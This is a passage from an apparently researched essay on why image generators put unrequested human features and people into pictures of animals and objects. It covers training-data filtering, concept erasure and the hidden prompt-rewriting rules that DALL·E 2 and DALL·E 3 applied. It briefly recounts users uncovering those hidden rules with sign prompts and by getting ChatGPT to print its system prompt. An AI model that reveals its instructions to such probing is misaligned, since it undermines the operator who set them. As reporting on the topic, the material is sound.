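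If subjects leak into each other because they look alike, a woman and a dog should leak less than a cow and a horse, and a child and a chimpanzee should leak more. This would be easy to test, but the collection contains no people, only animals, fruits and vegetables.

### Verbs, clothes and professions

A prompt can bring in human features without naming a person. OpenAI used DALL·E to draw "a baby daikon radish in a tutu walking a dog", and ZME Science's *This AI module can create stunning images out of any text input* quotes OpenAI's researchers as being interested in how the model "adapts human body parts onto animals" when given such activities. Another of their prompts, for a radish blowing its nose, plainly implies a nose. A radish sipping a latte needs some way to hold the cup, but leaves could serve as well as fingers. Gloves on a hedgehog suggest hands with five fingers, though a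 cartoonist might draw mittens on paws.

Professions carry more associations. Kasaei and Rohban point out that "a doctor" may consistently produce a man in a white coat, although the prompt mentions neither. For "a fox working as a doctor", a white coat would be a sensible addition, but the same learned associations could also wrongly give the fox a man's face or hands. The generator would then have attached "doctor" to the right subject but transferred too much of the word's human meaning. Kasaei and Rohban's example concerns people, so it does not establish that this happens with foxes.

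One user's experience suggests that word choice can matter a lot. In *Found a word that creates perfect human/animal hybrid* (2025), a post on Adobe's community forum, the user describes trying to make baroque royal portraits of animals. An example prompt with the phrase "rhino-human hybrid" had worked for a rhinoceros, but with "pig" in place of "rhino", the generator kept giving the animal human hands. When the user wrote "anthropomorphized" instead, the results were right "every time".

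This is a single anecdote with no count of images, and the user disliked the hands in a picture that was supposed to have some human traits. A plausible explanation is that "human hybrid" suggests a mixture of bodies, while people often use "anthropomorphized" for cartoon animals that wear clothes and stand upright but keep their paws. The hands may also have come from the royal portrait style, since painted kings usually have visible hands. Generating a few dozen pigs with each wording, with and without the portrait style, would distinguish between these explanations.

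Explicitly asking for human parts does not give a user precise control either, at least in older models. Davis (2022) tried prompts such as "a cat with human hands instead of paws" and "a rabbit with human ears", and reported the results in *DALL-E is really lousy at body parts and object-parts*.

### Blends that are absent from the training images

Co-occurrence and misplaced words don't fully explain a picture of something that no training image shows and no prompt describes. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) propose a third mechanism in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. They theorise that diffusion models sometimes produce results in the empty space between two neighbouring modes, which are clusters of similar training examples.

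A simple case shows why. Suppose the training data consist of only two values, −1 and +1, in equal numbers, and the system adds noise with variance σ². Given a noisy value x, the best estimate of the original is

tanh(x/σ²)

This curve rises gently when there is a lot of noise but is almost a step when little noise remains. At σ = 0.1, the best estimate jumps from nearly −1 to nearly +1 as x moves from −0.05 to +0.05. Neural networks tend to learn smooth curves, and a network that replaces the step with a slope will predict values such as 0.3 near the middle. Some generated values then end up between −1 and +1, where there were no data.

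Aithal and colleagues observed this in a model trained on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. Some of the 100 million numbers it generated fell in the gaps between clusters. Fewer did so when the researchers used more training data or more noise-removal steps, or moved the clusters further apart. When they replaced the network's prediction with the exact mathematical one, the in-between values disappeared, which is strong evidence that the smoothing caused them. When the training data formed 25 clusters in a square grid, the in-between points appeared only between nearest neighbours.

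Aithal and colleagues then trained a model on images that contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, yet about 5% of the images it produced showed the same shape twice. The blending occurred in the network's internal representation, not between pixels, so the result was a clean second square instead of a blur. Another model, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background, produced hands with missing or extra fingers. The training photographs all showed whole, real hands, so mislabelled or half-hidden hands cannot be the reason. The researchers offer interpolation as a possible explanation for the extra fingers in large generators, but do not claim to have proved it for those systems.

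None of the experiments included animals, and the models for numbers, shapes and hands did not use prompts, so the theory does not yet cover human-animal mixtures. It could be extended to them only if human and animal images were close together in the network's internal representation. This is easier to imagine for a person's hand and a chimpanzee's hand than for a person's hand and a fox's paw. The theory is not needed to explain the angler's fingers around a tench, because they appear in the training photographs.

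Aithal and colleagues found a signal that could help test the idea. In the later part of noise removal, the model's prediction of the finished picture fluctuated more for impossible results than for normal ones. On the hand pictures, a threshold on this fluctuation removed 80% of the faulty images and kept 81% of the good ones. If foxes with human fingers showed the same instability and ordinary foxes did not, interpolation would become a more plausible cause, because attaching "woman" to the wrong animal would not obviously produce that instability.

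## Removing sexual and violent images from the training data, 2022 to 2024

A generator that had never learned to draw people could not add a rider to a picture of a horse. One of OpenAI's early models, GLIDE (filtered), came close to this. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) released it as a smaller version of the diffusion model described in *GLIDE*, which they thought too easy to misuse to release without safeguards. They trained the smaller model on several hundred million images after removing those that contained people, along with some violent images and hate symbols. They tried to make it draw people with adversarial prompts but never got a recognisable human.

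This is good evidence that removing people from the data prevents stray people, because a model that draws no recognisable people on demand is unlikely to add one unasked. But Nichol and colleagues were looking for whole people, not for human features on animals, such as fingers on a hedgehog. They also found that their filtered model produced some recognisable facial expressions when they put it into a public program that uses CLIP's scores for guidance. They attributed this to CLIP's training on unfiltered images.

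Removing images of people may also have made the model worse at drawing animals. The filtered model was much worse at unusual combinations, such as "a hedgehog using a calculator", than a model of the same size trained on OpenAI's full dataset. Perhaps a model learns what using a calculator looks like from pictures of people doing it. However, the two datasets came from largely different sources, so the lack of people may not be the reason.

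### How OpenAI filtered the data for DALL·E 2

OpenAI removed only graphic violence and sexual content from the training data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, and kept images of people. According to OpenAI's June 2022 description, its staff wrote a specification for each category, collected a few hundred examples that fitted it and a few hundred that did not, and trained a classifier on them. They then enlarged this set by active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose which images people label next.

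OpenAI chose images for people to label in two ways, one for each kind of mistake a classifier can make. To reduce false positives, it set the classifier to flag nearly everything harmful, along with many harmless images, and had people label the results. Most of these images were harmless, which also limited the labellers' exposure to harmful ones. This method could not find harmful images that the classifier missed, so OpenAI also trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and noted which harmful images they tended to miss. It then searched the unlabelled collection for similar images and had people label those.

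Finally, OpenAI chose the threshold, the score above which it removed an image. It set the threshold to miss as few violating images as possible and accepted many false positives, reasoning that it would be easier to teach a model something new later than to make it forget something. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not violate OpenAI's policy.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. Unlike the public model of 2021, both learned from pictures of people. When asked for explicit or violent content, the filtered model generally produced less of it. For the prompt "a ceo", it produced almost only men, while the unfiltered model produced mostly men. OpenAI found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. It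 suspected that the data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

For pictures of animals, the number of people left in the training data matters more. A fall of 14% leaves most pictures of women in place, and the pictures removed were not a random selection. A photograph of an angler holding up a tench is not sexual, and most people would not consider it violent. A strict violence filter might remove some hunting and fishing photographs, but OpenAI did not report whether its own filter did. Unless it did, the model would still have been trained on the same photographs of people holding fish.

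### Giving the remaining images different weights

OpenAI did not want filtering to make its model more biased, so it gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 75% of the dogs but only 50% of the cats. Two thirds of the remaining pictures then show cats, so a model trained on them will probably draw too many cats. Multiplying the training error on every dog picture by 2 restores the balance.

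In a real dataset nobody knows in advance which groups the filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the original and the filtered dataset, to guess which of the two an image came from. The weight of each image is

P(unfiltered|image) / P(filtered|image)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The formula also reproduces the result for cats and dogs. Dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so the probability that a dog picture comes from the unfiltered data is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, and its weight is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives a cat picture a weight of 0.75, half that of a dog picture.

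OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak so that it would pick up the broad categories the filter had affected. A strong one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead. The weights reduced the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" to 1% each, and a model fine-tuned with them behaved much more like the unfiltered one.

Reweighting is a sensible remedy for bias, but it works against any reduction in unrequested people. If removing some pictures of women from the training data had made unrequested women rarer in generated images, giving the remaining pictures more weight would largely reverse that. OpenAI measured neither effect.

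Removing near-duplicate images may have done more to keep people out of some pictures of objects than removing sexual and violent ones. Near-duplicates made up almost a quarter of OpenAI's dataset, and the company removed them because its earlier models sometimes copied training images. Across 50,000 prompts, a model trained with the near-duplicates reproduced a few hundred training images, while a model trained without them reproduced none. Many of the near-duplicates differed in some detail, like pictures of the same clock showing different times. Shop photographs of the same person in different T-shirts vary in a similar way, so removing near-duplicates might prevent models from copying people when given product names, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 did.

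In 2023 OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images in DALL·E 3's training data, so that they removed fewer pictures, and added narrower filters for important sub-categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. According to OpenAI, this gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women. The company did not say how much data it recovered, or whether the additional pictures of people changed how often people appeared in images when the prompt had not asked for them.

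### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

In November 2022, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, filtered its training data more heavily for version 2.0. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that a model able to generate both children and pornography would lead to disaster, so the company had to block one or the other (Fortune, 2022). It chose to remove the sexual images, and some users accused it of censorship.

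Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) states that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. It also reports that the new dataset greatly improved architecture, interiors, landscapes and wildlife. This is the only statement by a developer about how a heavily filtered model handled animals. The company gave no figures, and it had also made the dataset more diverse and replaced the text encoder, so the improvement may not be due to the filter. The wildlife images might also have had sharper fur without having fewer stray human hands.

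Stability AI released version 2.1 within weeks of 2.0. It made the filter less aggressive to reduce false positives, trained 2.0 further on the enlarged dataset, and reported better anatomy and hands. This is the closest any of the developers came to saying that over-filtering had harmed a model's images of human bodies, but the extra training could have improved hands by itself. The model's documentation, as hosted by Microsoft, still includes a warning that faces and people "may not be generated properly".

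The filter seems to have had its intended effect on what people made. In *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), searches for "nsfw", "nude" and "naked" returned 128 results for models based on Stable Diffusion 2.x, compared with more than 179,000 for 1.x and more than 300,000 for SDXL, which came out in July 2023. Some of that gap may reflect users' preference for the other versions.

With guidance, a model trained on fewer pictures of people can add people to pictures of foxes more often. In the earlier invented example, people appeared in 5% of fox pictures and 30% of all pictures, and a guidance weight of 2 gave about 0.6%. If a filter reduces people to 10% of all pictures but doesn't change the fox pictures, the same formula gives 2.4%, because a person is now weaker evidence that a picture is not of a fox. If the filter also halves the share of people in fox pictures, to 2.5%, the result is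 about 0.6% again. In this idealised calculation, the result depends on the share of people both in pictures of the particular animal and in the whole dataset. Nobody has published either figure for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 12 June 2024, the company said the model overcame common faults in hands and faces, according to The Next Web's *Stability AI launches Stable Diffusion 3* (2024). Users soon posted images of mangled hands and women with upside-down bodies, and a woman lying on grass became the standard example of these faults.

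According to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*, many of them blamed the removal of sexual images. Justin Maier, founder of Civitai, a site for sharing image models, agreed. He had already argued that leaving some body parts out of SDXL's training data also affected how it drew others, including fingers. The reporter could not confirm the explanation, and Stability AI did not reply to a request for comment.

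*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), Stability AI's research paper on Stable Diffusion 3, gives this explanation some support. It confirms that the model's developers removed explicit images before training. But they also removed near-duplicates and images with low predicted aesthetic scores, and either step could have made awkward poses rarer in the training data. The paper's human evaluation covered visual quality, lettering and how well images followed the prompt, but did not test anatomy separately.

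Maier said that Stability AI had filtered sexual images out of SDXL's training data, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* says that the company appears to have gone back to using them. SDXL's technical report gives no details, so both accounts are inferences from what the model could and could not draw, which is weak evidence of what was in the data.

In its July 2024 *License Update*, Stability AI attributed the faults mainly to "body poses and words that were too rarely seen in the training set". Over-filtering could explain this, but the company did not say why they were rare, and a training set can lack people lying on grass for many reasons. In October, the company introduced Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a picture of a woman lying on grass and conceded that the earlier model "didn't fully meet our standards", as PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass*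 (2024) reports. Neither statement names filtering as the cause, which has not been established. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same model with and without the filter and compare how many malformed bodies each version produces.

### Controlled tests of filtering

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained one image model on collections that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images, from none to 9.6%. They gave each version 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, but did not count how often human bodies appeared in the results. At the original share of 1.2%, the model produced unsafe images for 20.6% of all the prompts, compared with 16.6% after the researchers removed every image their classifier flagged.

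Filtering did not measurably worsen three standard scores, which cover similarity to real photographs, match to captions, and predicted human preference. This is evidence against the idea that filtering makes a model worse in general. It is weaker evidence about Stable Diffusion 3, because none of the scores measures anatomy specifically. The training images were also mostly the output of other generators, which had learned about bodies from their own data. And removing 1.2% of a collection is a milder change than a filter that "dramatically" reduces the number of people.

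On the safe prompts, about 1% of images counted as unsafe whatever the training data contained. OpenAI had worried in 2022 that unfiltered data might lead to explicit images even for innocuous prompts, but this model showed no sign of that. The result doesn't carry over to hands in images of fish, because training photos of tench often include an angler's fingers, while explicit content rarely appears alongside harmless subjects.

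Two other results suggest what would happen if developers tried to filter out the hands. At a fixed amount of training, unsafe output depended on the share of unsafe images in the training data, not their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output in a collection of 8 million and 26.2% in a collection of 1 million. Adding thousands of pictures of tenches without hands might therefore work as well as removing the trophy pictures. Even after the researchers discarded every image that any of four classifiers flagged, the model produced unsafe images for 13.6% of prompts, and they concluded that it could assemble unsafe pictures from safe parts. A generator could likewise put a hand around a fish after learning about hands and held objects from other pictures.

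Removing images of one kind of person from the training data can also make a model worse at generating things that usually appear with them. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) trained models on two collections after removing the pictures of children that a detector found. They then prompted the models with "playground", "woman" and "mother", 50 times each. The filtered model trained on LAION-Face had more difficulty producing a recognisable playground, but the one trained on CC3M did not. Their explanation is that every picture in LAION-Face contains a human face, and most of the faces in playgrounds belong to children, so the filter removed most of the playgrounds. In CC3M, 58.1% of the pictures contain no people, so enough playgrounds remained.

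The tench presents the same problem as the LAION-Face playground. If nearly every photograph of the fish includes an angler, a filter that removes images of people will leave the model with hardly any tench to learn from. The model might stop drawing fingers, but it might also lose the ability to draw a convincing fish. The filter should do less harm to images of foxes, because many fox photographs contain no people.

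Filtering also changed how the models drew the people who remained. The word "mother" produced older-looking women, and with LAION-Face the pictures of mothers and women looked more like paintings. Creţu and colleagues tried a second filter with fewer false positives, which removed some side effects on LAION-Face but caused new ones on CC3M, including fewer playgrounds. An overall quality score mostly did not change significantly. This is a reason for caution about the reassuring scores in *No Safe Dose*, because an average over many subjects can stay level while one of them gets worse.

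### Removing a concept after training

Retraining a large model on cleaner data is expensive and does not always work. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.0 could still generate nudity despite its filtered training data. The alternative is concept erasure, which alters a finished model so that it no longer generates a chosen thing. In principle, a developer could use it to stop a generator from adding unwanted riders to pictures of horses.

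Removing one concept from an image model tends to affect others. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) tests models that each had one of 13 concepts removed by prompting them for the other 12. Removing "Van Gogh" also changed pictures of "Picasso" and "Church", and some removal methods did much more damage than others. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) finds that concepts that look like the target, or are related to it in meaning, often come out distorted. By that pattern, a model with the concept of people removed might have trouble with statues, dolls and chimpanzees, but should have less trouble with a fox or a teapot.

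*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the boundaries of an erased concept are hard to control. Erasing "car" left "red car" intact, and erasing "red car" affected red buses. If the same holds for people, erasing "person" might not remove "fisherman". The paper also lists attribute leakage among the side effects and notes that the usual tests of erasure miss it. For example, if a developer erased "fisherman", the prompt "a fox beside a bearded fisherman" could produce a fox with a beard.

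## Rules that add descriptions of people to prompts, 2022 to 2025

In July 2022 OpenAI tried to correct a skew in DALL·E 2's pictures of people by changing users' prompts rather than the image model. The company's own data filters had probably worsened the skew by removing more images of women than of men. On 18 July OpenAI announced a technique that would make these pictures reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. It applied when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without stating race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it. The announcement did not explain how the technique worked.

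Users discovered the added words by writing prompts that ended just before the text of a sign. Anything DALL·E 2 added to the end of such a prompt would probably appear on the sign. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman with a sign that read "BLACK". A pixel-art version of the prompt produced a woman and the word "FEMALE". When Zhang asked for a stick figure in front of a sign, DALL·E 2 drew a man with the caption "BLACK MALE".

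These words were a strong clue because image generators at the time seldom produced legible text that was not in the prompt. An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the system modified "underspecified" prompts by adding a race and a gender, "with weights based on the world's population". The stick figure was an early case that this rule fit poorly. Zhang's prompt contained the word "person", but a stick figure has no skin colour and usually no gender.

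### A sign and no person

Andy Baio, a Twitter user, tried the prompt "a sign that spells", which mentions no person. According to Offert and Phan's *A Sign That Spells* (2022), DALL·E 2 returned images of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa", "black", "Asian" and "female". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding keywords like these to only some prompts.

OpenAI's technique for prompts about people altered a prompt about an object, and the pictures contained people. By OpenAI's own description, the technique should not have applied to that prompt. The check for people may have made a mistake, or OpenAI may have applied the technique more widely than it had announced.

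The added keywords explain the lettering better than they explain the people, since a sign on a wall with no one near it would also match "a sign that spells woman". DALL·E 2 may have used "woman" both as lettering and as something to draw, which would fit Rassin and colleagues' finding that it often gave one word two roles. But people often hold signs in photographs, so the model could have drawn a person because of that co-occurrence, whatever the sign spelled. Comparing images from "a sign that spells woman" and "a sign that spells bread" would show how much the keyword contributed.

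Appending a word is also a crude way to describe someone, because nothing ties the word to the right subject. DALL·E 2 might have drawn a black horse if the system added "black" to "a firefighter on a horse", or a female robot if it added "female" to "a firefighter and a robot". Nobody published a test of such prompts, but DALL·E 2 often gave properties to the wrong thing in Rassin and colleagues' tests.

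### DALL·E 3's rules on descent and gender

With DALL·E 3, in October 2023, OpenAI stopped appending keywords to prompts and instead had GPT-4 rewrite them completely, which allowed each description to be attached to a particular person. The company calls adding specific detail "grounding" and gives the example of "a cat dancing to music" becoming "an orange cat dancing to calypso music". OpenAI wrote that the system changed only ungrounded prompts. In an early trial, the people in DALL·E 3's pictures had been mostly white, young and female, so the company tuned the rewriting to describe people more diversely.

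The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* prints what appear to be the instructions. Anyone could obtain them by asking ChatGPT. It returned the same text to different accounts, so the model probably had not invented them, although OpenAI had not confirmed the wording. One rule required prompts to specify a descent and a gender for each person in an image. Several conditions were meant to limit this rule: "Adjust only human descriptions", leave "unseen people" and the origins of fictional characters alone, and keep to the number of people the user requested.

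Other instructions in the same text worked against these limits. By default, ChatGPT had to write four captions that were as different as possible. Each had to be more than three sentences long and describe every part of the picture in detail. A four-word prompt about potatoes did not contain enough detail for that, so GPT-4 had to invent more, which could easily include onlookers.

The demand for detail can therefore lead GPT-4 to add an onlooker the user didn't request, and the rule on people then leads it to specify the onlooker's descent and gender. The shorter rewriting instructions that Betker and colleagues published contain no rule about descent or gender, yet they produced the astonished customers in the pizza shop. Deleting the rule on people would presumably have removed the ethnicities from DALL·E 3's rewritten prompts, but not all of the extra people.

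OpenAI seems to have used several versions of the rule. In *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user posted a version in which all descents should be chosen "with EQUAL probability". DALL·E 2 had instead used the proportions of the world's population. The posted version gives six examples of descents, including both "Caucasian" and "White". Read literally, it would make a third of people white and leave out East Asians, although GPT-4 could go beyond the examples.

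The thread *WOW, massive unwanted diversity injected into Dall-E API prompt* began with a prompt about a child named Kate making pizza with her friends. In the rewritten version, Kate was Caucasian and her four friends were Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle-Eastern. The original prompt already mentioned friends, so the rewrite added ethnicities but no unwanted people. Another user reported a farm scene in which a boy, his mother, his father and a passing driver each had a different descent, but said the image did not reflect this diversity well. A description in the rewritten prompt may thus have only a weak effect on the image, in which case a count of faulty prompts would overstate the number of faulty images.

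Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which also used DALL·E 3, showed signs of a cruder method. Know Your Meme's *Ethnically Ambiguous AI Prompt Injection* collects posts from October and November 2023 with pictures that contain misspelled versions of "ethnically ambiguous" as lettering. One prompt asked for a hybrid of a knight and an astronaut, another for Homer Simpson with swords pointed at him. ChatGPT's instructions exempted memes and fictional characters, but Bing may have used different instructions. The posts were selected because they were odd, but unrelated users are unlikely to have got the same phrase by chance.

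### The potato kings

The instruction to change only human descriptions did not always work. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that over-grounding had sometimes added people to scenes or led to "attributing human characteristics to non-human entities", and gave two rewritten prompts about potato kings as examples.

In the first, tiny kings in crowns sit on thrones and look out over a kingdom of potato farms and villages, with no people in it. In the second, the kings stand in a palace built of golden potatoes. A middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin and curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles and straight blonde hair are among the potato citizens below them.

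The image model drew the two human listeners because the text it received described them. GPT-4 had correctly treated the kings as potatoes. The word "citizens" may have caused the error, since citizens are normally people. Or GPT-4 may have added two listeners to fill out the scene and then applied the rule that every person needs a descent and a gender. The wording fits the rule closely, since each listener gets about twice as many words of description as the kings.

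OpenAI did not publish the user's original prompt, so it is unclear whether the word "citizens" came from the user or from GPT-4. ChatGPT wrote four captions at a time, so the clean caption and the faulty one may have come from the same request.

The example shows people added to a scene of potatoes. It doesn't show the other fault OpenAI described, a human trait given to something that isn't human, such as a potato with an ethnicity. A user in the forum thread about Kate mentions something closer to that, a "South Asian Dark Elf", and calls such results "a small and hilarious price to pay" for less biased pictures. But an elf looks mostly human, so giving it an ethnicity is an easier mistake to make than giving one to a potato.

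Describing a person in a prompt can also change other parts of the image. OpenAI's system card includes a concert scene in which a woman plays the violin beside a male guitarist. When the prompt called the guitarist Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, although the prompt did not mention her ethnicity. Calling him African did not have that effect. In another scene, an old man reads a newspaper in a park, and adding the word "Japanese" changed the blurred background as well as the man. This is attribute leakage, caused by the kind of word that the rewriting rule adds. It could in principle affect a potato standing next to the Filipino man, but OpenAI's examples involve only people and scenery.

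### Why "king" and "citizen" are hard

Words such as "king", "citizen", "chef" and "guard" usually refer to people, but storytellers also use them for animals and vegetables. A rule based on a list of such words would treat every potato king as a person. GPT-4 takes the rest of the sentence into account, so it should make this mistake only some of the time.

Suppose that it gives a non-human character a human description, or adds a described human beside it, in 10% of rewritten captions. If the four captions are independent, the chance that at least one of them is faulty is

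1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

A user who asked for potato kings would then get a stray human in about one request in three. Suppose also that the error rate is only 0.5% for prompts without such a word, like "a banana", and that one non-human prompt in ten has one. The average error rate per caption is

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1.45%

With these invented rates, a tenth of the prompts produce more than two thirds of the errors. A developer who tested the rule on a broad sample of prompts could therefore find a low average error rate and miss a serious problem with talking animals and other characters.

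The few published examples of plain object prompts are consistent with a low rate of unwanted people. Baum and Villasenor's *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024) reports that DALL·E 3 rewrote "generate a banana" to describe a ripe banana on a white background. In OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E-3?*, the rewriting placed a grid of cubes in isometric perspective with even lighting. In Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, it added a sunset and a snow-covered mountain to a watercolour of the Seattle skyline. None of the three rewritten prompts added a person. However, the cubes and the skyline are the companies' own demonstrations, and three prompts are far too few to detect an error rate of 0.5%.

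Another of ChatGPT's rules, meant to disguise real people, required the model to replace titles such as "king" and "queen" with "public figure". If GPT-4 mistook a potato king for a caricature of a real monarch, it would replace the title with a term that applies only to humans. This did not happen in OpenAI's two published captions, which both kept the word "kings".

A developer can make the rule stricter, so that it applies only when a prompt clearly describes a person. That would keep human features out of more images of objects such as potatoes, but the rule would also miss more of the prompts it was written for. Baum and Villasenor found that it was already missing some. DALL·E 3 turned "a group of rich people" into a "diverse group" but added no similar wording to "rich people". Some pictures for "rich people" showed only scenery and no people.

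### OpenAI's tests of the rewriting

OpenAI compared six versions of the rewriting process. ChatGPT used either its original instructions or instructions tuned to improve the descriptions of people. In four of the versions, a second language model revised ChatGPT's text before it reached the image model.

| ChatGPT's instructions | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
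|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

The scores combine accuracy on several tasks, and OpenAI cautioned that they are meaningful only relative to each other. So a score of 64.0 does not mean the system mishandled 36% of prompts.

DALL·E 3 launched with the version that scored 64.0, 13.1 points below the best. OpenAI said it had weighed performance against complexity, user experience and waiting time. A second rewrite added between 10.3 and 13.1 points, compared with 3.2 for tuning the instructions alone, but it requires running another language model before every picture.

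The scores don't show that OpenAI knew how to keep people out of the potato king images and chose not to. According to the system card, the evaluation checked whether the system added race and gender to the prompts that needed them, and in what proportions. A version that added them to every prompt could still score well. If the tasks also included prompts that should stay unchanged, a higher score would imply fewer unwanted additions, but OpenAI did not list the tasks.

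### Whether the rules are justified

The argument for the rules is based on what image models draw without them. Baum and Villasenor asked DALL·E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times in March and April 2024, and all 20 people appeared to be white, male and young. The rewritten prompts had added the tailored suit and the office tower but did not specify ethnicity, gender or age, so the image model filled those in. When an instruction leaves such details open, the model falls back on whatever its training has made most likely, so the instruction is not neutral in practice.

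Better training data would address the cause, but collecting it takes much longer than writing a paragraph of instructions. One participant in the forum thread called prompt changes "the least bad option" until such data exists.

Critics object to the method and to its secrecy. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told New Scientist that OpenAI's change to DALL·E 2 was a "sticking plaster" that made the system seem less biased. Offert and Phan argue that OpenAI treated its model as a finished picture of visual culture and corrected the user's words instead of the model. Salvaggio's main objection, in *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”* (2023), is that users don't know about the changes. They cannot tell which parts of a picture come from their own words, and researchers cannot measure a model's bias if their prompts are changed before reaching it.

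For some prompts, more diversity makes a picture less accurate. Baum and Villasenor point out that a realistic street scene in Reykjavik should not have the same mix of people as one in Tokyo. In February 2024, users showed that Google's Gemini chatbot was producing racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people, and its co-founder Sergey Brin said, "We definitely messed up on the image generation." Gemini's soldiers and OpenAI's potato citizens both resulted from attempts at diversity that ignored the context, but in Gemini's case the user had asked for people.

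The rules are meant to stop a model from drawing the same kind of person again and again. A picture of potatoes has no such default to correct, so even someone who accepts the argument for the rules can object to the Filipino man among the potatoes. Applying the rules to any non-human subject can spoil the picture and has no benefit. It is harder to decide how strict the condition for applying them should be, because a stricter condition would spoil fewer of these pictures but also miss more prompts about people, and the right balance depends on how many misses a developer would accept.

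The secrecy of these rules is easier to fix. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) proposes letting users explicitly set the mix of people they want. Its system then writes several versions of the prompt in those proportions. In tests on 36 prompts, the skin tones in the images moved in the intended direction. Thirty of the prompts named occupations and none tested animals, but a user who wanted a picture of potatoes would have no reason to set a target for people.

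### Farms with and without rewriting

So far, the evidence on non-human subjects consists of selected examples, but Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk (2025) ran a proper comparison in *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*. They wrote 48 prompts about dairy and pig farms and had DALL·E 3 generate 100 images from each, 4,800 in total. Half of the prompts ended with a request not to rewrite them, which included the words "DO NOT add any detail, just use it AS-IS". DALL·E 3's API returned the text the image model had received, so the researchers could check whether the request had worked.

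With rewriting, all the images for "A dairy farm" showed cows on pasture. One rewritten prompt described a vast field of lush grass under a clear blue sky. When the researchers suppressed the rewriting, 60% of the images showed cows indoors, feeding through metal barriers. For "A pig farm", 99% of GPT-4's rewritten prompts described pigs outdoors. Without rewriting, 96% of the images showed pigs indoors, behind railings on concrete floors.

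The image model usually drew an indoor farm when it received the user's own words, so the rewriting was probably the source of the pastures. Nobody could have established this from the finished pictures alone. The effect can be strong even on a subject that has nothing to do with descent or gender.

Asking for realism did not help much. When the prompt requested an image of "the reality" of most farms, 94% of the dairy images and 91% of the pig images still showed animals outdoors. GPT-4 rewrote these longer prompts even when asked not to, though more simply, and the figures fell only to 77% and 81%. Microsoft had recommended the same request in *What is prompt transformation?* to customers who wanted less embellishment. It later documented that customers cannot disable the rewriting.

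Suppressing the rewriting did not always make the images more accurate. For dairy farms in the United States, 4% of the unrewritten images showed cows with access to pasture, close to the real figure of under 3%. For New Zealand the share was 29%, but about 99% of cows there have access to pasture. The rewritten prompts produced more accurate images of New Zealand, presumably because GPT-4 added grass whatever the country.

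Sheng and colleagues could only guess why GPT-4 tended to describe cows in pastures, because OpenAI has not published its full guidelines. They suggest that developers may consider indoor farming too disturbing. GPT-4's training data may also have contained more descriptions of green fields than of feed barriers, in which case OpenAI would not have needed a rule about cows.

The researchers sorted the images by whether the setting was indoors or outdoors. They did not count farmers or look for human features on the animals, and they state that they did not examine how the animals' bodies were drawn. A rewritten prompt might add people, such as a farmer leaning on a gate, or remove them by replacing a milking parlour full of workers with an empty field. Sheng and colleagues have made their images public, so anyone could count the people in both halves of the collection without generating new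 ones.

### Loyal dogs and masculine bears

Human ideas about animals can also shape a picture without adding a human body. For *Owls are wise and foxes are unfaithful* (2025), Aman, Nadeem and colleagues gave DALL·E 3 six prompts of the form "Generate an image of a loyal animal" and made 100 images from each. All 100 loyal animals were dogs, most of the wise ones were owls, and the unfaithful ones were usually foxes. In one of those images, a fox with a cunning look sneaks up to a henhouse.

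The fox's cunning look is a borderline case. Cunning is a human judgement about foxes, but the user asked for an unfaithful animal and should expect the picture to show that somehow. The same face would be an unwanted human trait in a picture prompted by "a fox in a forest".

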